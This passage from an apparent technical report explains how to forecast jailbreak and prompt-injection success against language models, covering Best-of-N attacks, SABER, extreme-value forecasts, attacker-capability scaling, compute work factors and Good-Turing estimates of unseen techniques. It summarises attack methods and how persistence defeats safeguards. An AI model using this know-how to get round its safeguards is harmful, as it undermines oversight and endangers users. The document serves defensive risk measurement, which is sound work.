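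Refusals also affect the comparison. Fable 5 answered only 56% of the attack attempts, compared with 91% for Opus 4.8. Among the answered attempts, the strongest attack succeeded about equally often against both models (9.7% for Fable 5 and 10.1% for Opus 4.8). Refusing is a real defence, so the lower overall rate of successful attacks on Fable 5 is an advantage. But much of that advantage could disappear if an attacker found a way to make Fable 5 answer more often.

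For Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. This is compatible with Franco's 8.19%, because Anthropic reserves "critical" for cyber jailbreaks of its highest grade, and most of Franco's successes did not involve cyberattacks. Anthropic's grade also depends on how easily an attacker could obtain the jailbreak. A jailbreak that a trusted tester keeps confidential gets no points for this, so it can score higher after someone publishes it. The grade is useful for deciding how urgently to respond, but it's a poor measure of what a worst-case adversary could do, because that adversary may already have the method.

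Franco attacked Fable 5.1 with a newer attacking model, which weakens the comparison between versions. The newer attacker could explain part of the rise from 2.72% to 8.19%, but it wouldn't explain why the strongest attack's success rate on child-safety requests fell by almost half. At the least, a developer can't assume that one version's test results apply to the next.

Frequent releases also make it hard to tell how long a model's safeguards would withstand attack. If nobody ever publishes a universal jailbreak of Fable 5, its safeguards may have been strong, or attackers may have moved on to its successor, Fable 5.1.

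## Can a small test predict what many more attempts would achieve?

Franco's attacks on Fable 5 involved only a brief search for a way to make the model comply with each request, and a patient attacker would search longer. Testers can't run every attack for as long as an attacker might, so researchers have developed ways to predict the success rate after thousands of attempts from the results of about a hundred. These forecasts address the simplest source of the gap, which is that an adversary can repeat a known method more times than the testers did.

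### When every attempt fails

Suppose each attempt has the same chance p of success, independently of the others. The chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

p = 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If n attempts all fail, the success rate is below about 3/n at 95% confidence.

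If Larch's red team makes 3,000 attempts at one request and all fail, the 95% confidence upper limit on the success rate is still about 0.1%. At that rate, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.63). To show with the same confidence that 1,000 attempts have less than a 1% chance of any success, Larch would need about 300,000 failures in a row.

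The rule also applies to scenarios. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that attacks on browser agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 succeeded in none of 129 test scenarios. That is a very good result, but it is compatible with a true success rate as high as about 2.3%, or one scenario in 43. Even this limit assumes that the test scenarios resemble a random sample of the situations the agents will face.

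Smaller tests can miss much higher success rates. Anthropic gave an automated attacker 200 attempts in each of its computer-use scenarios, and none worked against Claude Opus 4.5 with extended thinking. Anthropic concluded that the model had saturated the benchmark. All the success rates it published for 200 attempts on this test are multiples of one fourteenth, which suggests that there were only 14 scenarios. If so, the attacker could have failed in all of them even if its true success rate were as high as 19% of scenarios.

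Some common statistical tools hide this uncertainty. Bootstrapping, for example, estimates the error in a result by repeatedly resampling the data. If the data contain only failures, every resample does too, and the interval runs from 0% to 0%. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), a study of repeated jailbreak attempts, warns readers about such intervals and gives the exact upper limit for its own as 3.6%. (For 100 trials the rule of three gives 3%. The 3.6% comes from a two-sided interval, which is slightly wider.)

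Larch also has to be clear about what it has tested. If it spreads its 3,000 attempts over 100 requests, each request gets only 30. The average success rate is then below about 0.1%, but the rate for any single request could be about 10%.

### Why the average misleads

Calculating the effect of more attempts from the average success rate can give a badly wrong answer, as the results for Opus 4.5 show. The security company Gray Swan tested the model's resistance to prompt injection while it used software tools, drawing on attacks that had worked against several models. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the figure for 100 attempts would have been about 99%.

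If every attempt had the same 4.7% chance of success against every target, the chance of at least one success would be 38% in ten attempts and 99% in 100. The measured rate after 100 attempts was far lower because some targets are much harder than others. Attacks on the easy targets succeed early, so most later attempts are against targets where attacks seldom or never succeed.

Suppose Larch's 100 forbidden requests form four groups of 25, with success rates per attempt of 10%, 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%. The average is 2.8%. If every request had that rate, the attack would succeed on 94 of them within 100 attempts, but with the four groups it would succeed on only about 43. That number would rise to 68 after 1,000 attempts and 91 after 10,000. For a given average success rate on the first attempt, ASR@N is highest when all requests have the same rate, so applying the average to every request gives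 an upper limit on ASR@N.

Anthropic's coding tests of Opus 4.5 show the same pattern, although the attacker could refine its attack as it went. Without extended thinking, the success rate rose from 0.7% on one attempt to 17.5% within 200 attempts. It would have reached 75% if the targets had been identical and the attempts independent.

This kind of analysis requires more than a single score. VentureBeat compared the safety documents of four developers in mid-2026 and found that Anthropic reported prompt-injection results at several numbers of attempts, while OpenAI, Google and Meta did not.

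### The Best-of-N power law

In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) studied an attack that needs almost no skill. A program resends a harmful request with small random changes until the model complies or the program reaches N attempts. They tried it on 159 requests and checked the apparent successes by hand. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the unaltered requests succeeded 0.6% of the time. With up to 100 altered attempts per request, the success rate was 41%, and with up to 10,000 it was 78%.

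Across many models, the results roughly followed a power law,

−log(ASR@N) = a × N^(−b),

where a and b are constants that the researchers fit to each model's data. The two larger figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet imply that b is about 0.28, so ten times as many attempts cut −log(ASR@N) nearly in half. Hughes and colleagues fitted the law to the first 1,000 attempts and predicted the success rate after 10,000 for text, or 7,200 for images and audio. The predictions were off by 4.6 percentage points on average. They were consistently too low for the models that the attack eventually broke most often.

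The power law is surprising because, on any single request, the chance that all N attempts fail shrinks exponentially, as (1 − p)^N, where p is the chance that one attempt succeeds. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains how the average failure rate can fall much more slowly than the rate for each request. A small number of requests have very low success rates, and they account for most of the average failure rate when N is large. Under mild conditions, the average follows a power law with exponent b only if the number of requests with success rates near p is proportional to p^(b−1) as p approaches zero.

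This also explained an exception in the original data, where repeated attempts broke Meta's Llama 3 8B faster than any power law would predict. Every request succeeded within the permitted number of attempts, so the test had no group of extremely hard requests to slow the curve. The curve therefore depends on the choice of requests as well as the model. A long-range forecast depends mainly on the hardest requests, and a short test gives the least information about those.

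### SABER

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) proposed a forecasting method called SABER in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. SABER directly models how the success rate per attempt differs between requests. It assumes that these rates follow a Beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. For a given β, a smaller α means that more requests have success rates close to zero.

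The tester makes n attempts at each request, counts the successes, and finds the values of α and β that make those counts most likely. For large N, the forecast is

ASR@N ≈ 1 − [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × N^(−α),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The share of requests still unbroken shrinks by a factor of 10^α each time the number of attempts grows tenfold. An "anchored" version starts from the success rate that the tester has already measured after n attempts, and so doesn't need β:

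ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α.

Feng and colleagues tested the anchored version on 12 combinations of attack, target model and automatic judge, using 100 attempts per request to predict the result of 1,000. The anchored version's average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simple baseline. The baseline used each request's measured success rate as its true rate, so if all 100 attempts at a request had failed, it predicted that further attempts would fail too.

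The average error makes both methods look slightly better than they are, because in five of the 12 combinations the true success rate after 1,000 attempts was above 98%, which made a large error unlikely. In the other seven, SABER was still much more accurate, with an average error of 2.3 points against 17.2 for the baseline. But its forecast was too low in nine of the 12 combinations. In the worst case it predicted 82.5% when the true figure was 88.6%. A safety case that used SABER should therefore round the forecast up.

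Feng and colleagues also found that the best attack for one attempt may not be the best for many. Against GPT-4.1-mini, a trained attack called ADV-LLM beat random changes to the text on the first attempt, but the random changes had overtaken it by the fifteenth. A red team that compares attacks by single-attempt success could therefore choose the wrong one for simulating a persistent attacker.

### Two forecasts for the same model

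The anchored formula gives a rough forecast for Opus 4.5. Between ten and 100 attempts, the share of attacks that failed dropped from 66.4% to 37%, a factor of 1.79. That makes α about 0.25, and the forecast for 1,000 attempts is

1 − 0.37 × (100/1,000)^0.25 = 79%.

This is a shortcut because SABER normally estimates α from the number of successes on each target, and the published figures are only averages.

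The same averages also fit a very different explanation. Suppose each attempt has a 7.5% chance of success on 63% of the targets and no chance on the other 37%. With more attempts, the success rate would then level off at 63%.

| Attempts | Measured | All targets alike | 63% equally weak, the rest immune | Anchored formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% | – |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% | 34% | 33.6% |
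| 100 | 63% | 99% | 63% | 63% |
| 1,000 | Not reported | 100% | 63% | 79% |
| 10,000 | Not reported | 100% | 63% | 88% |

The number of successful attempts against each target would help show which explanation is right. If the breakable targets are equally weak, most of them would have been broken roughly five to ten times in 100 attempts, but if the power law holds, many would have been broken only once or twice.

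A single Beta distribution doesn't fit all three measurements. One that matches the results for one and ten attempts predicts 85% success after 100, but the measured rate was 63%. *Depth, Not Breadth* reported a similar problem with an attack that combined several techniques. The attack succeeded nearly every time on some targets, rarely on others, and never in 100 attempts on a large share. To fit these results, the study had to add a separate group of targets with a success rate of exactly zero. But 100 attempts aren't enough to distinguish an immune target from one on which the attack succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, because the second target would also survive all 100 attempts 99% of the time.

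In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) argues that a fixed power law instead underestimates persistent attackers. In experiments on small open models, the exponent grew with N, so the share of unbroken requests shrank faster than a fixed power law would predict. Biroli fitted a different statistical model to 100 altered versions of each request, with 300 answers to each version, and checked it against a separate run of 10,000 versions with one answer each. On the two language models tested this way, its estimates of the share still unbroken were off by a factor of about 1.2, compared with 1.7 and 1.9 for the Beta distribution. The rising exponent may help explain why Hughes's and Feng's forecasts were more often too low than too high.

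Biroli also found a reason to distrust the far end of any such curve. Once the attack has broken every request in the test set except the hardest, the average failure rate depends only on that request. With 400 requests and a lenient judge, this happened after about 100 attempts on one model. More attempts beyond that point would reveal little about other requests, so Larch would learn more by adding new requests.

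Errors in α affect forecasts of the number of attempts needed much more than forecasts of the success rate. If α for Opus 4.5 is between 0.20 and 0.30, the anchored formula predicts a success rate between 77% and 81% after 1,000 attempts, but the number of attempts needed to reach 90% ranges from about 7,800 to 69,000. A developer therefore needs a much more precise estimate of α to state the gap as a ratio of attempts than to state it as a difference in success rates.

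The chance of a false success also grows with the number of attempts. If an automatic judge wrongly marks one harmless answer in 1,000 as harmful, 1,000 attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one false success. Biroli's two judges marked 4.4% and 0.3% of the same answers as harmful. When people checked a sample without seeing the judges' verdicts, they agreed with only 14% of the first judge's "harmful" verdicts and 79% of the second's. Biroli's forecasting model worked about equally well with either judge, so an accurate forecast of a judge's verdicts may still greatly overstate the harm.

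### Forecasting the most dangerous request

SABER forecasts what happens when an attacker tries the same requests many more times. Developers also need to know what happens when users send many more requests, because a new request may be far more effective than any in the test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) presents a method for this based on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood.

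The tester draws a sample of requests, perhaps 1,000, from the same source as the requests the model will face in use. For each one, the tester estimates p, the probability that the model's answer shows the harmful behaviour, and converts it into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

which rises as p rises. For a wide class of distributions, the highest scores follow a pattern called a Gumbel tail, in which the logarithm of the share of requests that score above ψ falls along a straight line:

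log S(ψ) = cψ + d.

The tester fits c and d to the ten highest scores and extends the line. The most dangerous of n requests should have a score near the point where S equals 1/n, so the forecast is

ψ = −(log n + d)/c,

which the tester converts back into a probability.

Suppose the top 1% of Larch's test requests each get a harmful answer in at least 1 in 10,000 attempts, and the top 0.1% in at least 1 in 1,000. The values of −log p at these thresholds are 9.2 and 6.9, so −log p falls by a quarter as requests become ten times rarer. If this trend continues, −log p will fall to 5.2 for the most dangerous request in 10,000 and to 3.9 for the most dangerous in 100,000. A value of 3.9 corresponds to a probability of about 2%, which is 20 times the threshold for the top 0.1% in the test.

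Jones and colleagues tested the Gumbel-tail method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100, 500 or 1,000 requests to forecast how dangerous the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 requests would be. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the scores. Since 72% of the Gumbel-tail forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth, some of the others must have been very far off to produce that average. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler method. For a safety case, that difference may matter more than the average error, because an underestimate makes the model look safer than it is.

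These tests measured the probability that a model would produce one particular harmful text, which takes little compute to calculate. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 or 500 answers to each request and counted those that contained a key piece of information. The average error was only a factor of about 1.5 (0.17 orders of magnitude). But the forecast depends heavily on the ten highest scores, so a different sample of test requests can change it noticeably.

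### Cheaper estimates of rare failures

Most of the computation in such forecasts goes into estimating p when it is very small. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) showed in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that small values of p are common. They gave 313 harmful requests to several open models without using a jailbreak. Llama-3.1-8B's single most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but at least one of 10,000 randomly sampled answers was harmful for 74% of them.

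Sampling 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of computing, so Angell and colleagues used a shortcut called importance sampling. They altered the model's internal signals to create an unsafe version that often gives harmful answers, and sampled from that version instead. They then weighted each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to produce it compared with the unsafe version. If half of the unsafe version's answers are harmful, and the original model is 5,000 times less likely to give each of them, the original model's rate of harmful answers is 0.5/5,000, or one in 10,000.

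The method can estimate a harmful-answer rate of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples. With 500 ordinary samples, a tester would have only a 5% chance of finding even one harmful answer. The method requires access to the model's internals, which a developer has but most outsiders don't. The unsafe version must also produce the same kinds of harmful answers as the original.

Angell and colleagues then asked another AI model to reword each request in 25 ways without trying to evade the safeguards. Some of the rewordings changed the estimated rate of harmful answers by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Microsoft's Phi-4, the rate rose from about one in a million to 19%. An attacker who asked the original question a thousand times would almost certainly fail, while one who happened to use the best rewording would probably succeed within four attempts. A success rate measured for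 one wording is a poor guide to how well the model protects the information.

They also used estimates for 30% of the reworded requests to predict the worst case among the other 70%, with good results. But they split the rewordings at random, so nearly every original request would have had versions in both groups. The test shows that the method can predict the effect of new wordings of familiar requests, which is easier than predicting the effect of new requests.

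### Attacks that must work every time

So far, one success in N attempts has counted as a win for the attacker, but some attackers need several successes in a row. A service may ban an account after its first blocked request, and an automated cyberattack may need a series of answers without a refusal. If a request succeeds with probability p on each attempt, it succeeds k times in a row with probability p^k.

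Suppose an attack works 90% of the time on half of its targets and 10% of the time on the other half, for an average success rate of 50%. With ten attempts per target, it succeeds at least once on about 83% of targets and all ten times on about 17%. As attempts increase, the hardest targets determine how quickly the share with at least one success approaches 100%. The easiest targets determine how quickly the share where every attempt succeeds approaches zero. If the success rates follow a Beta(α, β) distribution, that second share eventually falls in proportion to k^(−β), where k is the number of attempts. A forecast for an attacker who must succeed every time therefore depends on β, which SABER's anchored formula ignores.

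Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) tested how much published results change under a stricter standard, which counts a jailbreak as successful only if an automatic judge calls it harmful ten times in a row. This lowered the attack success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points compared with a single verdict. But when they removed the randomness from the judge, the success rate didn't drop. The drop in their main results therefore came from inconsistent grading and doesn't show how often an attack would fail on repeated use. To measure that, a tester would have to generate a new answer for each attempt and grade it consistently.

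### Attackers who learn

All of these forecasts assume that future attempts will come from the same distribution as those in the test. This is true for Best-of-N attacks, because their random changes don't depend on the model's replies. But a person or an adaptive program uses each failure to choose the next attempt, so the chance of success can rise during the attack.

The prompt-injection defences that held for about 250 rounds before failing are an example. After 200 rounds without a success, the rule of three would have put the attacker's success rate below 1.5%. The calculation would have been correct for an attacker who kept drawing from the same set of attacks, but this attacker was still improving.

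Anthropic's public challenge may be another example. It ran for a week, and all four successes came in the last two days. If each of the four successful participants had been equally likely to finish on any day, the chance of this would have been about 0.7%. Working through eight questions takes time, which explains some of the delay, but the result is still hard to reconcile with a constant success rate.

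An attacker can also switch to a better method. Hughes and colleagues needed about 6,000 attempts per request to reach a 74% success rate against Claude 3.5 Sonnet with random changes alone, but only 274 when they added a second published technique. The first attack's curve fitted its own data well but couldn't predict the effect of adding the second technique. Using it to estimate the number of attempts needed to reach 74% would have given a figure about 22 times too high.

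A result also does not carry over reliably to a different use of the same model. VentureBeat reported that prompt injections against Claude Opus 4.6 never succeeded in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, with extended thinking, they succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% within 200. No injections had succeeded against the previous version, Opus 4.5, in Anthropic's computer-use test with extended thinking, so a forecast based on that version would also have been wrong.

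The distribution can change in the defender's favour too. In a live product, the developer may ban accounts or block an attack partway through, so an attacker may never get to make 10,000 attempts. A forecast from tests without these measures could be much too pessimistic, but it would still be a useful estimate of what could happen if an attacker got around them.

Larch can partly check the assumption by recording its red-team attempts in order, fitting a forecast to the first half of the campaign, and comparing it with the second half. If the attackers do much better in the second half than forecast, they are learning, and Larch shouldn't extrapolate from their average. If the forecast holds, Larch has some reason to trust it for similar attackers using the same methods. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real adversaries may adapt to the model and that their own tests don't cover this.

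A forecast estimates how well one known attack would do with a larger budget. This can raise the estimate of M(B) in the earlier formula without running the whole attack, but it adds no new attacks to K(B). The 79% forecast for Opus 4.5 applies to 1,000 attempts with the kinds of attack already in Gray Swan's pool, and a new technique could reach that rate in far fewer attempts.

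## Can weak attackers predict strong ones, and how long does a margin last?

SABER and similar forecasts vary the number of attempts and hold the attacker's ability fixed. A developer also needs to know how well someone more capable than its whole red team would do. It can't hire that person, but it can test several weaker attackers and measure how quickly success rises with ability. Language models make this practical because a researcher can change only the attacking model.

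### Success and the capability difference

Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming*, tested more than 500 attacker-target pairs drawn from 27 models. Of these models, 22 played both roles and five, from Google and OpenAI, served only as targets. Safety-trained models often refuse to help with red teaming, so the researchers first retrained the 22 attackers to remove their refusals. Each attacker tried 50 requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, using one or both of two published methods that adapt to the target's replies. A request counted as a success if any of up to 25 attempts worked, and each pair's score came from whichever method did better.

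The measure of ability was the score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. An attacker's average success rate rose almost linearly with its score. Scores on the social-science questions predicted success better than scores on the science and mathematics questions, which may mean that good attackers rely on persuasion.

Against any single target, the relationship is an S-shaped curve. To write it down, convert each exam score to odds, so that 80% becomes 4 to 1 and 60% becomes 1.5 to 1. If the attacker's odds are a and the target's are t, the capability difference is

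δ = ln(a/t),

which is zero when the two are equally capable. For each target, Panfilov and colleagues fitted

ln(odds of a successful attack) = kδ + c.

For their median curve they give k = 1.5 and a second constant of −0.7. The second constant can't be c, because the separate fits for the targets behind the curve have a median c of about 1.2. It makes sense as the value of δ at which half the requests break, and c is then 1.5 × 0.7 = 1.05. The curve becomes

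odds of a successful attack = 2.9 × (a/t)^1.5.

Suppose Larch's chatbot scores 80% on the exam and the red team's attacking model scores 60%. The odds of success are 2.9 × (1.5/4)^1.5 = 0.66, a success rate of 40%. An attacker that also scored 80% would succeed 74% of the time, and one that scored 90% would succeed 91% of the time. (Taking −0.7 as c would lower the first figure from 40% to 10%, so the reading matters.)

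Individual targets vary widely around the median curve. For an attacker exactly as capable as its target, the fits for individual targets predict a success rate of 18% against Llama 3.2 1B and 95% against Qwen2.5 32B. Raising an attacker's exam score from 50% to 95% would have about the same effect as switching from the first target to the second. The median curve also leaves out four early Llama models that fitted it poorly. Against one of them, Llama 2 7B, an equally capable attacker would succeed less than 2% of the time. Exam scores alone are therefore a poor guide to how robust a particular model is, which agrees with UK AISI's competition data. In February 2026 Panfilov and colleagues revised the paper and changed "Laws" in its title to "Trends", which better describes such scattered results.

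### Attackers stronger than any in the sample

The strongest attacker in the experiment scored about 62%. Applying the curve to a stronger attacker assumes that only the difference in ability matters. Under that assumption, a 90% attacker would do as well against an 80% target as a 62% attacker does against a 42% target. The experiment tested pairs like the 62% attacker and 42% target, but none with an attacker near 90%.

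It does offer some evidence about stronger targets, because a curve fitted to the Qwen2.5 models predicted the results fairly well for five Google and OpenAI models that were more capable than every attacker. The individual fits were loose, however, explaining only about 30% of the variation for OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with an average of 60% across all targets. There was no similar check of predictions for stronger attackers.

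The exam also measures attackers poorly near the top of its scale. Going from 90% to 95% roughly doubles an attacker's odds of a right answer and, under the formula, triples its odds of a successful attack. A few questions with wrong answer keys could produce or hide that change in score.

Panfilov and colleagues nevertheless used the curve to forecast how well human red teaming will work, treating a person as an attacker who scores 89.8%. By the formula above, that person would succeed 90% of the time against a target scoring 80%, 47% against one scoring 95%, and 7% against one scoring 99%. They conclude that people will become less effective attackers once models surpass human ability.

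The forecast holds only if the attacker's ability stays fixed, but people now attack models with the help of other models. People also reuse tricks that worked on earlier requests, and the paper acknowledges that the two tested methods don't. The evidence since then is mixed, as AISI's specialists took far longer to jailbreak the newer of two systems but still broke both.

Larch can get a more useful estimate from its own chatbot. It could attack the chatbot with five models of clearly different ability, fit the line to the four weakest, and check the prediction against the fifth. If the prediction holds, Larch can reasonably extend the line by one more step of similar size. It should trust the line's slope more than its height, because when Panfilov and colleagues compared their two attack methods, the better method shifted the whole curve but barely changed its slope. A new method could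 suddenly shift Larch's line in the same way.

### Success per unit of computation

An attacking model's ability also depends on how many tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) it can use. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study by AISI and the company Irregular, found that evaluators need to give recent models large token budgets to see what they can do in cyber tasks. A tester who sets a small budget will place the model too low on any curve of success against ability.

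Classical security deals with spending through the work factor, the computational effort an adversary needs to break a system. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, apply the idea to jailbreaks. A success rate after ten attempts treats every attempt as equally expensive, although some attacks use far more computation per attempt than others. They instead count arithmetic operations. A model with N parameters that processes L tokens uses about

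2 × N × L

operations, so a 7-billion-parameter model needs about 3.5 trillion to write a 250-token answer. They add up the operations used by the target, by any attacking model and by the judge, and plot the share of requests broken against the average computation spent per request. The main summary figure is the computation at which half the requests are broken.

They ran three kinds of attack on ten small open models, with up to ten steps per request. The results below show how many trillions of operations were needed to break half the requests for three sizes of Qwen2.5.

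| Target's parameters | Ready-made templates | Rewriting by an AI model | Gradient search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 8.2 | 15.5 | 20.0 |
| 3 billion | 13.4 | 33.9 | 173.7 |
| 7 billion | 22.8 | 38.9 | 399.7 |

Against the largest model, templates broke 94% of requests within ten steps and gradient search broke 73%. These rates understate the difference between the attacks, because gradient search needed about 18 times as much computation to break half the requests. An attacker will choose the method that needs the least computation, so the work factor is the smallest number in each row. It rises only 2.8-fold from the smallest model to the largest, while the computation gradient search needs rises 20-fold.

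Much of that 20-fold rise comes from the extra compute needed to run larger models, not from greater resistance. Each step of gradient search runs the target more than a hundred times, and the largest model has about 15 times as many parameters as the smallest. An attacker can avoid some of this compute by developing the attack on a small model and using it on a larger one. Gradient attacks developed on the smallest Qwen2.5 model succeeded on 15% of requests to Qwen3-8B, although the success rate then levelled off.

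Training can lower the work factor as well as raise it. Tulu 3, an open model, goes through several stages of training after it learns to predict text. The most efficient attack needed 52.4 trillion operations after the first of these stages but only 25.7 trillion after the last. Extra safety training on Qwen3-4B raised the work needed for template attacks by 16% and for AI rewriting by 43%. But it made the model easier to break by gradient search, which succeeded on 67% of requests within ten steps, up from 36%. In the safety-trained model, the work needed to break half the requests differed about fivefold between categories of harm.

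All these costs are for known attacks on models with at most eight billion parameters, and Ehghaghi and colleagues did not try adaptive attacks, which would probably cost less. They list an attack's cost as infinite if it never reached 50%, but this means only that ten steps weren't enough. Howe, Mckenzie and Hollinsworth found in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* that success rose smoothly with attack computation, even against models with adversarial training. Attackers gained more from extra computation than defenders did in every model studied, though larger adversarially trained models might eventually reverse this.

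### How fast a cost margin erodes

A count of operations stays the same from year to year, but its price doesn't, and better models may need fewer operations to do the same work. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. If a margin is m-fold and costs fall r-fold a year, it lasts

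ln(m) / ln(r) years.

FAR.AI put the cost of a universal jailbreak at $14,000 or more for Claude Fable 5 and $58 for Grok 4.5, a ratio of about 240. If attack costs fall 13-fold a year, a 240-fold margin lasts ln(240)/ln(13), or about 2.1 years, after which the $14,000 attack would cost $58. In cryptographic terms, the margin is 7.9 bits and shrinks by 3.7 bits a year, whereas Lenstra and Verheul allowed for a loss of about 1.4 bits a year when they set RSA key lengths.

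The rate varies with the kind of task and with how long ago AI first reached the level in question.

| Cost measured | Fall per year | Life of a 240-fold margin |
|---|---|---|
| A level first reached two years ago | 4.7-fold | 3.5 years |
| Games and puzzles | 7- to 10-fold | 2.4 to 2.8 years |
| All benchmarks together | 13-fold | 2.1 years |
| Mathematics | 16- to 19-fold | 1.9 to 2.0 years |
| A level just reached | 75-fold | 1.3 years |

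The last row assumes that the initial rate continues, but Roodman and Bye found that it slows. If it slowed steadily from 75-fold to 4.7-fold a year over two years, the margin would last about 1.8 years. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites a wider range of estimates, from 3.2-fold a year on a mathematics test up to a thousandfold a year. The same margin would last 4.7 years at the lowest of these rates and under ten months at the highest.

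The 2.1-year figure assumes that the cost of attacks falls as fast as the cost of benchmark scores. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) measured the cost of scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, none of which involves getting past a safeguard. Attackers also pay for things that don't get cheaper with AI. Suppose $8,000 of the $10,000 attack on Larch's chatbot pays for an AI model's time and $2,000 pays for new accounts to replace banned ones. After two years the AI's share has fallen to $47, but the attack still costs $2,047. Nearly all of that cost comes from replacing banned accounts, so Larch would gain more by making accounts harder to replace than by increasing the computation needed to extract each answer.

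The margin a developer needs depends on how long the model stays in use. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 about five months after Fable 5, and at a rate of 13-fold a year, costs fall only about threefold in that time. A model used for three years would need a margin of about 2,200-fold on its first day. Models with downloadable weights need the largest margin, because their developers can't withdraw them.

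Attack costs can also fall faster than the benchmark trend, or drop all at once. When Hughes and colleagues added a second published technique to Best-of-N, the number of attempts needed fell 22-fold, equal to 1.2 years of price decline at the annual 13-fold rate. Publishing a private method has a similar effect, since newcomers no longer have to pay for months of development. Updating the target can also cut the cost, as the later stages of Tulu 3's training did.

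Attackers can improve their tools without waiting for a new model. *The “Bubble” of Risk*, from Princeton's technology policy centre (CITP), argues that adversaries with few resources can make AI agents considerably better at cyberattacks, and that safety evaluations should therefore account for computation and change over time. AI agents now also help people find new attacks. Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* describes an operator who used one to run 674 attacks on a Meta model in about three hours.

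An estimate based only on the falling price of existing abilities also misses abilities that no attacker had before. If the best freely available attacking model's exam score rises from 60% to 80%, its success rate against Larch's chatbot rises from 40% to 74% on the median curve, even if no attacker's budget changes. Panfilov and colleagues therefore recommend that developers re-test their deployed systems whenever someone releases a substantially stronger open model. For Larch, such a release is a better reason to repeat the red-team campaign than a fixed schedule.

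## What do past discoveries reveal about attacks not yet found?

Forecasts based on more attempts, more skilled attackers or falling prices show how far a known kind of attack might go, but not how many attacks are still undiscovered. Ecologists have a similar problem. In the early 1940s the naturalist Alexander Corbet, who had spent two years trapping butterflies in Malaya, asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species he would find on a second trip. The best clue is the number of species that were rarely caught. If many species appear only once in a collection, the collector has probably missed many others. Testers can reason the same way by treating each attack technique or software flaw as a species.

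### Techniques seen only once

Alan Turing devised the simplest estimate while breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. Suppose Larch's red team has recorded 1,000 successful attacks, and 12 of them each used a technique that appears nowhere else in the record. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next success will use an unseen technique is

f₁/n = 12/1,000 = 1.2%,

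where f₁ is the number of techniques seen exactly once and n is the number of successes. To see why, remove one success from the record and check whether its technique appears among the other 999. For 12 of the 1,000 it doesn't, so 1.2% of the successes would have surprised someone who had seen all the rest.

Surprises become likely as successes accumulate. At 1.2% each, the chance of at least one new technique in the next 100 successes is 70%.

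The estimate doesn't show how many techniques are missing, because the same 1.2% could come from one fairly common technique or a thousand very rare ones. The statistician Anne Chao derived a lower limit on the number missing, f₁²/(2f₂), where f₂ is the number of techniques seen exactly twice. If f₂ is six, Larch has probably missed at least 12 techniques.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates a guarantee on the estimate's error that holds however common or rare the techniques are. With 1,000 successes and 95% confidence, the estimate is within about 16 percentage points of the truth, a margin too wide to be useful when the estimate is 1.2%. Guaranteeing an error within one point would take about 260,000 successes. Typical errors are much smaller than the guarantee allows. With six techniques seen twice, a standard approximation gives a range of 0.2% to 2.2%.

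Larch can also estimate the risk that would remain if it perfectly blocked every technique it knew about. If the 1,000 successes came from 50,000 attempts, unseen techniques should succeed on about 2% × 1.2% = 0.024% of attempts. Someone who searched the way Larch's contractors do would still have about a 51% chance of at least one success within 3,000 attempts.

### When a test finds nothing

A red team with no successes has no successful techniques to count. Software testers who have found no bugs can instead count the pieces of code that their tests reach. A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of random inputs and watches for crashes. Böhme's *STADS* (2018) treats each piece of code that an input reaches, and each bug it triggers, as a species. The chance that the next input triggers a new bug, called the residual risk, can't exceed the chance that it reveals any new species. *Assurances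 in Software Testing* (2018) therefore uses Good-Turing to put an upper limit on the residual risk of a fuzzing campaign that has found no errors.

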